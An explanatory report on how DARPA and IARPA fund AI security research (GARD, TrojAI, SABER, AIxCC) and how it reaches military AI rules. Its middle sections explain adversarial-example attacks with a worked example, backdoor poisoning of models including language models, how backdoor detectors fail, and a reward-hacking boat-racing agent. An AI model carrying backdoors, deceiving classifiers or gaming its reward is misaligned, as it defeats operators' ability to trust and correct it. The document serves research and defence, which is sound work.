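# Defence research agencies: how they fund AI security and shape the rules for military AI

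## What defence research agencies do and how their work reaches policy

A defence research agency is a government body that pays for or carries out research for the armed forces, but does not command forces or buy weapons in bulk. The best known is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the Eisenhower administration set up in 1958 after the Soviet launch of Sputnik. DARPA describes its mission as creating and preventing "technological surprise". Other governments organise the work differently. Britain and Australia employ scientists in their own defence laboratories, while the European Union pays groups of companies and institutes through a common fund. All of them now spend money on artificial intelligence. They study whether an enemy can fool a system and whether it will behave as its operator expects. Officials who write rules for autonomous and cyber weapons need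 answers to the same questions.

Defence research agencies do not write the rules for military AI. The Pentagon's policy office is responsible for Directive 3000.09, the department's rule on autonomous weapons, and Congress and foreign ministries also have roles. Research programmes therefore have to influence the rules through these other institutions.

DARPA works on the early stages of research and development at the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), an annual list of research spending, sorts the money into stages: basic research, applied research, advanced technology development, prototypes, full system development and improvements to equipment already in service. DARPA's whole request for fiscal year 2027 falls in the first three stages, apart from $113 million for running the agency. A weapons buyer works at the later stages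 and has to deliver working equipment in quantity and on schedule, and a military command uses that equipment. The same request includes $1.8 billion in research money for US Cyber Command, but this is for tools, training and networks for the command's own operations.

DARPA starts from a problem and looks for people to solve it, whereas the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that supports much of US university science, mostly chooses among questions that researchers propose, with other researchers as judges. DARPA works with the army, navy and air force but does not serve any of them directly. *The DARPA Model*, a collection of studies of the agency, connects this position with its willingness to take risks that the services may refuse.

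US documents from 2026 use several new official names. In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the government to call the Department of Defense the Department of War, although a formal change also needs an act of Congress, as Vincent (2026) notes in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a further order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order uses the existing legal definition of AI to define SI, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, so the new term covers the same systems, including simple image classifiers. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition,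 as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. On 13 November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which supplies AI tools to the forces, became the Super Intelligence Office, as Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) announced. Existing AI regulations stay the same unless Congress changes them, and Giella found both terms in use on several departments' websites. The Pentagon's "SI" does not have the meaning researchers usually give "superintelligence", which is a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities.

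### How a DARPA programme runs

DARPA is a small organisation that pays outside teams to do its research. It has had roughly 220 government employees, nearly half of them programme managers, who choose the problems and fund the teams.

A programme begins with one of these managers, who joins from a university, a company or another part of government for a fixed term, typically under five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. Before the agency commits money, the manager has to answer eight questions called the Heilmeier Catechism, named after DARPA's director in the mid-1970s. The manager must explain, among other things, what the project is trying to do in plain language, how people do it today, who would care if it succeeded, what it would cost, and which mid-term and final "exams" would show success. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* says the questions help decide whether a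 risk is worth taking. If an idea is too doubtful for a full programme, the agency may first pay for a "seedling", a small study meant to move it from "disbelief" to "mere doubt".

The agency then issues a public call for proposals. In a typical example, DARPA's Tactical Technology Office released *Cyber Physical Systems Executing in Real Time (CyPhER) Forge* (2026) on 25 February 2026 and issued an amended version a month later. DARPA's offices also keep broader calls open for ideas outside their current programmes. One of these, *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), gives applicants a year from 22 June 2026 to submit a short abstract, and only those the office then invites may submit a full proposal.

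DARPA often funds several teams, which it calls performers, to work on the same problem using competing methods. A performer may be a company, a university, a laboratory or a mixture of these. DARPA can also run prize challenges, which pay up to $10 million for results and attract inventors who would never bid for a defence contract.

A programme usually lasts four to six years and has well-defined measures of success. The manager divides it into phases, each with targets that the funded teams must reach, such as a detection rate or a time limit for repairing a fault. A team that misses its targets may lose its funding at the end of a phase, and DARPA will also close a whole programme that is not working.

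Someone other than the competing research teams has to measure their results, so DARPA commonly brings in a separate evaluation team, often from a government laboratory or a non-profit research centre, to prepare the test data, run the trials and score everyone the same way. A good test can be a programme's most lasting contribution to policy, because it remains useful to anyone who later has to judge a similar system, even after most of the competing methods have lost or gone out of date.

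When a DARPA programme ends, it either hands its results to another organisation, which the agency calls transition, or closes without a handover. DARPA sees its own task as proof of concept and leaves implementation to "transition partners", which may be a military service, another agency or a company. If no partner has money for the next stage, a technically successful programme may leave behind only papers and some published code. Programme managers also serve fixed terms, so by the time officials draft a rule on a subject, the manager who knew the research best has probably left DARPA, occasionally for the office drafting the rule.

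The US intelligence services have their own version of DARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which also pays outside teams to do high-risk research. It reports to the Director of National Intelligence rather than the Pentagon.

### What DARPA spends, and how much of it goes to AI

The administration has requested $5.039 billion for DARPA in fiscal year 2027, about 5% more than the 2026 total of $4.789 billion. For fiscal year 2026, which ended in September 2026, Congress enacted $4.322 billion, and the Pentagon's budget list adds $467 million from Public Law 119-21, the tax and spending act of July 2025. DARPA's website lists the 2027 request and the $4.322 billion but not the additional $467 million, so its figures suggest growth of about 17%.

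These sums are small by Pentagon standards. The 2027 request for DARPA is 1.5% of the $343.7 billion that the department wants for all research, development and testing, and about a third of 1% of the $1,450 billion total in the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Any influence DARPA has on how the military handles AI comes from something other than the size of its budget.

DARPA's budget doesn't show how much the agency spends on AI, because no budget line is named for it. Until 2025 the lines were mostly named for fields of technology, such as electronics or information and communications. The newer titles, such as "Warfighting Performance" and "Access and Awareness", are even less informative. HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies*, a commercial summary of one budget line, lists AI alongside electronics, quantum science, photonics, materials, communications and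 cyber technology. DARPA requested $345.6 million for that line in 2026.

The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives a better figure. For this report to Congress, agencies sort their computing research into twelve categories. DARPA reported $322.3 million under AI for 2024 and an estimated $323.9 million for 2025, about 7% of its budget that year. The AI amount proposed for 2026 was a quarter lower.

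| DARPA, $ million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | 4,409 (actual) | 4,789 (enacted, plus July 2025 act) | 5,039 (requested) |
| AI category | 324 (estimate) | 242 (proposed) | – |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 262 (estimate) | 196 (proposed) | – |
| Electronics for computing | 731 (estimate) | 1,001 (proposed) | – |

The AI row is best read as a minimum for DARPA's AI spending. The council has a separate table for AI work that agencies report under other headings, and DARPA does not appear in it, although some of its cybersecurity research plainly uses AI. DARPA also reports nothing under robotics and autonomous systems, despite its programmes on autonomous aircraft, so that money must be counted elsewhere. The fall in 2026 may turn out smaller than shown, since the council warns that actual spending on computing research tends to exceed the proposals. The share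 of the AI money that goes to security cannot be calculated because the category combines "AI security and resilience" with basic methods, human-AI collaboration and standards, without subtotals.

### Security, safety and autonomy

AI security, AI safety and military autonomy are different problems, but the same programmes often touch on all three, and official documents tend to conflate them.

AI security deals with deliberate attacks on AI systems. In a well-known experiment, US university researchers stuck a few black and white strips on a stop sign, and an image classifier classified it as a speed-limit sign. Researchers call an input like this, which causes a working model to make an error, an adversarial example. AI security also covers using AI to defend other systems, for instance by finding flaws in software before an intruder does.

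AI safety deals with harm that can occur without an attacker. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for the game's score. The program learned to score well by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets over and over, and it never finished the race. Its designers had specified the wrong goal by rewarding the score instead of finishing the race.

Military autonomy is how much a weapon does without a person. Israel's Harpy, a munition that entered service decades ago, circles over an area and dives on enemy radars it detects, with no further order from an operator. It needs no machine learning, so a rule on autonomous weapons and a rule on AI will not cover the same things.

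Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. Even if a classifier resists every known form of tampering, people must still decide whether a weapon should fire on its own. Requiring a human to approve each shot gives little protection if an enemy has manipulated what the screen shows. Funders sometimes address two of these problems at once. DARPA's AI Forge programme, for example, combines research on robustness against attack with research on interpretability (how models work inside) and control (how to keep them within limits).

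### Six channels of influence

An agency can affect policy before any research is complete, by choosing which research to fund. When it pays dozens of scientists for several years to study how to deceive image classifiers, the subject gains a vocabulary, a literature and specialists. An official who later asks what might go wrong with military AI will hear about deception, but may not hear about dangers that no agency paid anyone to study.

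Tools and tests are a more tangible way for research to reach policy. Programmes produce software, data sets and scoring methods, and the people who decide whether a system is fit for use are often short of all three. Once a military test office adopts a test, passing it can become mandatory in practice, even if no regulation requires it.

Demonstrations influence what officials believe is possible. A minister or general who has watched a machine perform a task will find it harder to dismiss the capability as science fiction, and may seek to acquire the machine or ask for rules on its use. But the organisers choose the conditions, so a successful demonstration can lead the audience to overestimate how well the system would perform in war.

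Another channel is the movement of people from research agencies into policy posts. Arati Prabhakar joined DARPA as a programme manager in the 1980s and directed the agency from 2012 to January 2017. From October 2022 to January 2025 she was President Joe Biden's science adviser and headed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which coordinates science policy across departments and helps to review their research budgets. In March 2023 she demonstrated ChatGPT to Biden in the Oval Office. That October he signed a wide-ranging executive order that included a requirement for developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Prabhakar's career is good evidence that former agency staff can gain access to a president, but it does not show that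 any DARPA finding shaped the order. AI companies were already using red teams by then.

People also move from military projects into the research agencies. Stephen Winchell, DARPA's director since May 2025, had been chief engineer of Project Maven, the Pentagon effort to apply machine learning to drone footage, and had worked with an AI security start-up. A director with that background knows what users of military AI complain about and can fund work on it.

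Agency staff and the scientists they fund also advise policymakers without leaving their jobs. They sit on advisory boards, brief diplomats and testify to legislators. DARPA's leaders appear before the congressional committees that write the annual defence laws and those that set the agency's budget, so they can inform lawmakers and ask them for money at the same hearing.

Funding conditions are the closest thing to rules. A funder can require an ethics review, restrict what recipients publish, or refuse to pay for certain kinds of weapon. These conditions bind everyone who takes the money and do not require a new law or treaty, but anyone who can get funding elsewhere can avoid them.

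### When research can be said to have changed a rule

A research programme can come before a rule without having caused it. In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document which holds that people should get an explanation when an automated system makes a decision about them. DARPA had just finished a large programme on explainable AI. Prabhakar was DARPA's director when it issued the call for proposals for that programme, and she was running the White House office that wrote the Blueprint when it was published. Her move between the two does not show that the programme influenced the Blueprint, because she took up the White House post only the day before publication, when the text must already have been complete. The programme might still have influenced it in some other way, but showing that would take separate evidence.

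Sometimes policy shapes the research. AI Forge, for example, took its three research topics from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. A research programme and a new regulation may also resemble each other because both respond to the same event, such as a serious cyberattack.

Stronger evidence comes from the rule and its drafting history. A citation of the research would count, as would a definition, numerical threshold or test procedure that first appeared in a programme's reports and has no other likely source. Earlier drafts are especially useful because they can show whether a provision was added after the results came out, which makes influence plausible, or was already there, in which case the results did not produce it. Testimony from the people who drafted the rule also carries weight, especially when they can say which sentence changed and why. An agency's claims about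 its own influence deserve less trust, since it has to justify its budget to Congress every year. DARPA's public list of achievements consists of technologies, including stealth aircraft, the internet and small GPS receivers, and contains no law, directive or treaty.

A contract, a shared meeting, a former agency manager in the relevant office or an agency tool on a tester's computer shows that the agency had a way to influence a rule, but not that the rule changed as a result. The tool may still matter a good deal in practice, because officials can apply an existing rule more strictly once they can measure compliance better. Showing this requires separate evidence, such as a system that failed a test it would previously have passed.

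Secrecy limits how far anyone outside government can take such an inquiry. Classified programmes account for $58.7 billion of the Pentagon's research request for 2027, about a sixth of the total. The movement of people has also become harder to follow. Vincent found in November 2026 that the Super Intelligence Office's website named only two of its officials, fewer than earlier versions had. The lack of a public record linking research to policy is therefore only weak evidence that the research had no effect.

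## GARD and SABER: testing whether military AI can be deceived

Three US research programmes have studied how an enemy might deceive or sabotage a military AI system. DARPA's GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) developed defences and published its test tools. IARPA, DARPA's counterpart in the intelligence services, ran TrojAI to look for sabotage hidden in finished models. DARPA's newer programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is putting together a red team to attack real ground vehicles and drones.

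### How a small change misleads a classifier

Training adjusts a model so that its loss is small. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. An attacker who can alter the input slightly looks for the alteration that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(f(x + d), y) over all changes d with ‖d‖ ≤ e

Here x is the input (for example, the brightness of every pixel in a photograph), y is the correct label, f is the model, L is the loss and e is the largest change allowed. The limit e is a rough substitute for requiring that a person not notice anything wrong. One common measure of the size of the change d, among several, is the largest change to any single pixel.

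A linear classifier shows why tiny changes to an image can fool a model. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results and labels the image "tank" if the total is above zero. Suppose a grey photograph of a tank has 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the total is 1.5. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, or about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. To lower the total as much as possible, the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative ones. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0002, but across 10,000 pixels the total falls by 2, to −0.5, and the classifier no longer labels the image "tank".

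Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the total by about 0.02, a hundred times less. A system that copes well with dust and rain may therefore still fail against an opponent who chooses the change. Deep neural networks are far more complicated than this classifier, but many respond almost linearly to very small changes, so they have the same weakness.

### A defence that comes with a proof

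Researchers usually test a defence by attacking it, but a better attack might still succeed. A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee. One of the best known is randomised smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019. The method adds random noise to each of many copies of an image, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer.

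Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of noisy copies that the model labels "tank". If p is above one half, no change shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the final answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and it converts a share into a number of standard deviations. The length of a change is now the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The proof works because a small change only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud overlaps heavily with the original. However the model's mistakes happen to lie, the share of "tank" answers cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖/σ), which stays above one half until the change reaches length R.

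With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the guaranteed radius is 0.64. The attack on the linear classifier changed 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each, a change of length 2, so this guarantee would not cover it. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of length 1, and putting a white sticker of 10 by 10 pixels on a black background is a change of length 10. Adding more noise can widen the guarantee, but it also makes the model worse at recognising ordinary images. In practice, p has to be estimated by running the model hundreds or thousands of times on each picture, which is a lot of computation for a small drone.

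### GARD's search for general defences

DARPA launched GARD in February 2019. In the agency's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), programme manager Hava Siegelmann said that the field had "rushed ahead" while paying little attention to the weaknesses of machine learning. Existing defences protected against the attacks they were designed for but failed against others. Siegelmann wanted defences that worked more like an immune system, which handles many threats and remembers them.

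DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, described an arms race that the attackers seemed to be winning. DARPA asked for a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against whole classes of attack, and a testbed to compare the defences. The work was to take four years. Every team building defences had to protect still images and either sound or video.

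The strongest general defence at the time was adversarial training, in which developers search for the most harmful changes to an input and train the model to answer correctly anyway. DARPA used it as the baseline but noted that it was slow and protected only against changes that were small by one chosen measure. A model trained to withstand faint changes across a whole picture may still fail when someone puts a sticker on the object.

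Tests of a defence can mislead if the attack is not adapted to it. The defence may only disrupt the calculation that a standard attack relies on, leaving the model just as vulnerable to an opponent who knows about the defence and allows for it. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and three colleagues adapted their attacks to each of thirteen recently published defences and defeated them all, although the inventors had tried to run adaptive tests themselves. DARPA therefore planned tests that give the attacker different levels of knowledge. In a "white box" test the attacker knows the whole model, in a "black box" test the attacker can only submit inputs and watch the outputs, and in a "blind" test the attacker cannot do even that. The white-box case is realistic for the military, since an enemy may capture a drone and take its software apart.

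DARPA also kept the organisations that built defences from running the testbed. But it limited the tests to published attacks, including those published while the programme was running, and told the funded teams not to invent new ones. The testers could adapt published attacks to their scenarios, but an enemy could also invent new attacks, so a GARD score is best read as an optimistic estimate of how a defence would perform in war.

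The main score was the share of lost accuracy that a defence recovered. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time normally and 10% of the time under attack, and a new defence raises its accuracy under attack to 66%. The defence has recovered 56 of the 80 lost points, for a score of 0.7. DARPA also divided the points recovered by the number that a baseline defence recovered. If the baseline, adversarial training, had recovered 28 points, the ratio would be 2. The second-phase targets for images were a score of 0.7 and a ratio of 2.

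| GARD targets: share of lost accuracy recovered / improvement over baseline | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 / 1.3 times | 0.7 / 2 times | 0.95 / 3 times |
| Sound and video | 0.3 / 1.3 times | 0.7 / 10 times | 0.95 / 100 times |

The last targets were extremely ambitious. A hundredfold improvement for sound or video is possible only if the baseline recovers less than about 1% of the lost accuracy. DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, lists the tools the teams produced but gives no scores against these targets.

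### What GARD released and who took it over

In December 2021 DARPA published a set of GARD tools for anyone to use. Bruce Draper, who by then managed the programme, compared this with cryptography, where researchers improve a system by letting others try to break it. As DARPA (2021) described them, the main tools were:

- Armory, a testbed that runs defences against known attacks under repeatable conditions.
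- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences that Armory uses. It began outside GARD, and the programme paid to extend it.
- APRICOT, a set of images for testing whether printed patches can mislead systems that detect objects.
- Training material from Google Research, made up of deliberately broken defences on which researchers can practise finding faults.

The practice defences addressed a failing that DARPA saw throughout the field. Researchers often believed that a defence would work against many attacks, then found that a slightly different attack got through. Teaching people to test properly may have done more good than any single defence, because the skill still applies when the models change.

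In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said the agency had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. That office could adapt the tools to military needs and offer them across the department. Turek warned that a well-designed sticker could make a model mistake a tank for a school bus, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). GARD was ending when Turek spoke, and the Pentagon had requested $10 million for it in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025.

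The receiving office's existing programmes continue under its new name, the Super Intelligence Office, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The website of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees realistic trials of major weapons, also directs testers to Armory, the toolbox and APRICOT. The tools are therefore available to the people who judge military systems, but the link does not oblige anyone to use them, and Turek gave no example of a system that failed a test because of them. Turek also called GARD's defences "state-of-the-art", which is a comparison with other defences and does not show how many attacks still succeed.

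### TrojAI and models with hidden backdoors

GARD dealt mostly with attackers who alter the inputs to a finished model. Attackers can also tamper with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing, which is called data poisoning. This can create a backdoor, or trojan, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger is present. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, gives the example of adding yellow squares to a few training pictures of stop signs and labelling them as speed-limit signs. In a military example from IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians classifies anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian.

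Ordinary testing will probably miss a backdoor, because the test data are unlikely to contain the trigger. An attacker with access to the model can also change its internal numbers, called weights, without touching the training data. Most buyers of AI never see how their model was trained, and many developers start from a downloaded model. TrojAI's teams therefore tried to write software that could detect a backdoor in a finished model.

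The programme started in 2020, and its final report appeared in January 2026. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programme tested tools for detecting backdoors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian measurement agency, and its partners produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams practised on some of these, then sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them against hidden models using machines cut off from the internet. The teams could not examine the hidden models by hand, and the results appeared on a public scoreboard. The rounds began with image classifiers and moved on to text, malware detection, simulated agents and finally large language models.

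Two detection methods emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the detector had similar clean and poisoned models to learn from. As models grew, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially in the later rounds with larger models. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

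In a 2024 round on language models, detectors from four teams perfectly separated clean from poisoned models, but the test set had only 12 models and each backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried the same detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, some results fell sharply, in the worst case to about the level of random guessing. This is a serious gap because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept an unreliable backdoor. Results were better for an earlier round on models that answer questions about a text, where most detectors lost little accuracy on weaker backdoors.

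Detectors also tended to overfit to a particular round, and methods that worked on images needed extensive changes to work on text. Some clean models set off false alarms because they had learned misleading shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass. Attackers can also exploit these unplanted shortcuts, known as "natural trojans".

The teams also tried to remove backdoors so that owners could keep expensive models. They reduced the danger but could not guarantee that a repaired model was clean. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and describe large language models as a "security crisis", because the possible triggers are too numerous and subtle for existing methods. Only 194 of TrojAI's models, about 1%, were in the large-language-model rounds, and none of these had more than 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The programme's manager and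 many of the researchers it funded co-wrote the report. They had reason to present the work favourably, which makes their admissions about its limits more believable. They recommend that organisations set up an AI red team or a certification body to test models before using them in critical systems.

### Why SABER moved the tests into the field

By 2025 researchers had been demonstrating attacks on AI for more than a decade, but usually in conditions that suited the attacker. They often had the model's weights and complete control of the image. In the field, a printed pattern has to work at changing distances and angles, in glare or bad weather, and on a camera that may be moving. The attacker also needs access to the system. One way to get it is model stealing, which means copying the model outright or approximating it by studying its outputs for many inputs. The attacker can then look for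 weaknesses in private.

DARPA opened SABER to bidders in March 2025, arguing that nobody had shown these attacks under operational conditions. Its programme page, *SABER*, calls the security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown". They could be smaller than feared, and DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), notes that alarming laboratory results may discourage the forces from adopting useful systems. The risks could also be larger. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, said that researchers had not fully explored how an enemy might combine methods, for example by breaking into a database to corrupt training data and then using the resulting weakness in the field. Bastian also said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling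 the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

The Pentagon has long had a set procedure for testing weapons against computer intrusion, in which cooperative checks are followed by a simulated attack. It had nothing comparable for attacks on AI. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to bidders, Bastian (2025) listed what was missing: adequate tools, tested procedures, a suitable testing ground and guidelines for certifying an AI red team. Directive 3000.09 calls for realistic testing of autonomous weapons, but testers cannot check whether a weapon resists deception unless they have a way to try to deceive it.

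SABER is meant to provide a model for a standing AI red team that adopts new methods as researchers develop them. Companies and universities contribute attack techniques, and one contractor combines them into a toolkit. A government team of laboratory scientists, research centres and military operators plans and carries out the attacks. Other DARPA and government projects provide the vehicles and drones. Bastian eventually wants a software agent that reads a description of a system and recommends which tools to try. The intended users include the operational test office, an army office that simulates enemy threats, and US Cyber Command.

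### The exercises and how DARPA scores them

SABER has two exercises of nine months each. In the first, a ground vehicle drives itself across country to a goal, and the red team tries to lower its average speed by interfering with its perception. In the second, a drone uses AI to complete a reconnaissance or strike mission after jamming has cut it off from its operator, and the red team tries to make the mission fail. The red team has to attack the AI itself. Breaking into the vehicle's computer to take over the steering does not count, because ordinary cyber testing already covers that. The programme excludes generative AI, such as chatbots.

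Each exercise contains four experiments of about a week, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The red team uses existing tools in the first experiment to set a baseline. DARPA expects its score to be 10% above that baseline in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth. The score is

1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The three weights θ sum to 1 and reflect what matters in a given operation. A cheap, quick and damaging attack makes the denominator small and the score high.

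Suppose the weights are equal and an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 15 km/h, so that P is 0.75, while T is 0.5 and C is 0.4. The score is 1 divided by their average of 0.55, or 1.82. To raise it by 40%, the red team could slow the vehicle to less than 6 km/h with the same time and money, or do the same damage with a little under half of each. A better score therefore means a more efficient red team, and it may be a poor measure of how much harm an enemy could do.

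The first known contracts date from early 2026. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million on 1 February, according to the award notice on BidPulsar, a site that collects government contracts. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three awards total about $12.6 million.

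DARPA had hoped to begin in November 2025. It planned the first exercise for months 5 to 13 of the programme, which would be June 2026 to February 2027 if counted from the February awards. On that schedule, the ground-vehicle tests would still be under way in December 2026. The contracts are the main public news so far.

### Finding flaws without fixing them

SABER's red team tests whether vehicles are vulnerable to attack but leaves the repairs to others. DARPA told bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the programme "is not interested in defense". The red team will share its findings with the systems' owners, but strengthening those systems is out of scope. The scoring gives no credit when a repaired vehicle survives an attack that had stopped it before, so SABER could meet all its targets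 without making the vehicles any less vulnerable.

There are good reasons to test first. GARD spent four years on defences without knowing which attacks would work in the field, and engineers could use SABER's results to decide where to concentrate. A buyer who knows about a weakness can also act without waiting for a new defence, by adding another type of sensor, keeping the system away from certain missions or refusing to buy it. And testers who are not responsible for the repairs have less reason to go easy on a system. But testing helps only if someone has the authority and money to act on the findings. TrojAI did not find a sure way of removing backdoors, which suggests that for some flaws the only safe response will be to discard the model.

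SABER's toolkit might also give US forces new ways to disable other countries' machines, even if it does little to protect US ones. When a bidder asked about attacking an enemy's AI-enabled drones, DARPA replied that this was "certainly within scope".

### What secrecy keeps from outsiders

GARD could publish its tools because it did not use military systems or data. SABER attacks machines that the armed forces could be using within one to three years, and a list of successful attacks would be valuable to an enemy. DARPA requires each lead contractor to be a US organisation that can handle secret material and has at least three senior staff with security clearances. People without a clearance cannot attend the exercises. Researchers need DARPA's approval before they publish anything, and universities have to keep foreign students away from the classified work.

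These restrictions are easy to justify for the details of an attack, but they also remove the outside checking that Draper considered essential for GARD. Independent researchers will not be able to tell whether a reported weakness affects one vehicle or a whole family of models, including civilian ones. Only people with clearances will see the field results that could confirm or correct open laboratory studies. Legislators and diplomats who want to know how often deception works in practice may have to rely on the Pentagon's summary. DARPA could release failure rates and test procedures without revealing the attacks, but its plan only commits the government team to pass its procedures and lessons to the offices that will take over the work.

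## The AI Cyber Challenge: a public contest to find and repair software flaws

DARPA also pays for AI that protects other software. Its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, offered prizes for systems that could find security flaws in widely used programs and repair them without human help. Researchers call these cyber reasoning systems. DARPA announced the results on stage at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, and made the finalists publish their code, whereas SABER's red team works largely in secret.

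An earlier DARPA contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016, had shown that machines could find and repair software flaws on a small scale. In its final, seven computers attacked one another's programs while repairing their own. The programs were small, came without source code and ran on a stripped-down operating system that DARPA had built for the contest. The winning machine, Mayhem, then entered DEF CON's contest for human hackers and finished last. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the technical paper by the team that won AIxCC, describes the Grand Challenge as a proof of concept. AIxCC used real open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and dropped the attacks between teams. A system had to show that a flaw existed but did not have to break into anything.

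### Why DARPA offered prizes

When the contest began, nobody knew how much large language models would help. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office in charge, said in the DARPA podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025) that many specialists had expected older program-analysis tools to win. The contest let 42 teams each try their own method, and DARPA could compare them on the same tasks before paying out most of the money. With ordinary contracts, DARPA would have had to choose among methods from written proposals.

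The seven best teams in the August 2024 semifinal received $2 million each and a year to improve their systems. The top three in the August 2025 final won another $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million.

Much of that money came from a civilian body, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research. ARPA-H joined in March 2024 and committed $20 million to the prizes and to putting the technology to use. According to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, ransomware attacks on US health care, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment, had risen by 300% in a decade. Hospitals depend on open-source software that volunteers often maintain, and use many kinds of device that must run day and night.

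Officials may have overestimated how much the contest could protect hospitals. The deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, told the DEF CON audience that a 2024 ransomware attack on the hospital group Ascension had probably cost up to $1.6 billion (The Record, *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition*, 2025). Ascension traced that attack to an employee who had mistakenly downloaded a malicious file, so better open-source code would not necessarily have stopped it.

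Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave technical support and donated $350,000 in language model credits for the final. Each team in the final could spend $50,000 on language models and $85,000 on Microsoft's cloud computers. About 94% of the model spending went to Anthropic and OpenAI. By donating, the companies also got a public demonstration of their products.

### How a cyber reasoning system works

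A program might read a person's name from a file and copy it into a 64-byte space in memory without checking its length. A name longer than 64 bytes will overwrite the memory next to that space, which may crash the program or let an attacker take control of it.

A cyber reasoning system first has to find a candidate flaw. The traditional method is fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing doesn't require understanding the code, but random changes rarely produce a valid PDF file or a correctly compressed message, so fuzzing may never reach code that runs only on valid input. A language model can instead read the source code and pick out suspicious places. Most AIxCC finalists used both methods and passed results between them.

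The second step is to prove the flaw with an input that triggers it, which AIxCC's organisers called a "proof of vulnerability". In the example, this would be a file with a 65-character name. The system runs the program on that input with a memory checker, which stops the program at the first illegal write. This test screens out many of the false alarms that language models produce when they only read code.

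Next, the system writes a patch. It gives a language model the crash report and lets it search the surrounding code for the cause. The right repair is to check the name's length before copying it. Enlarging the space to 128 bytes would stop the original crash, but a 129-character name would still cause the same problem.

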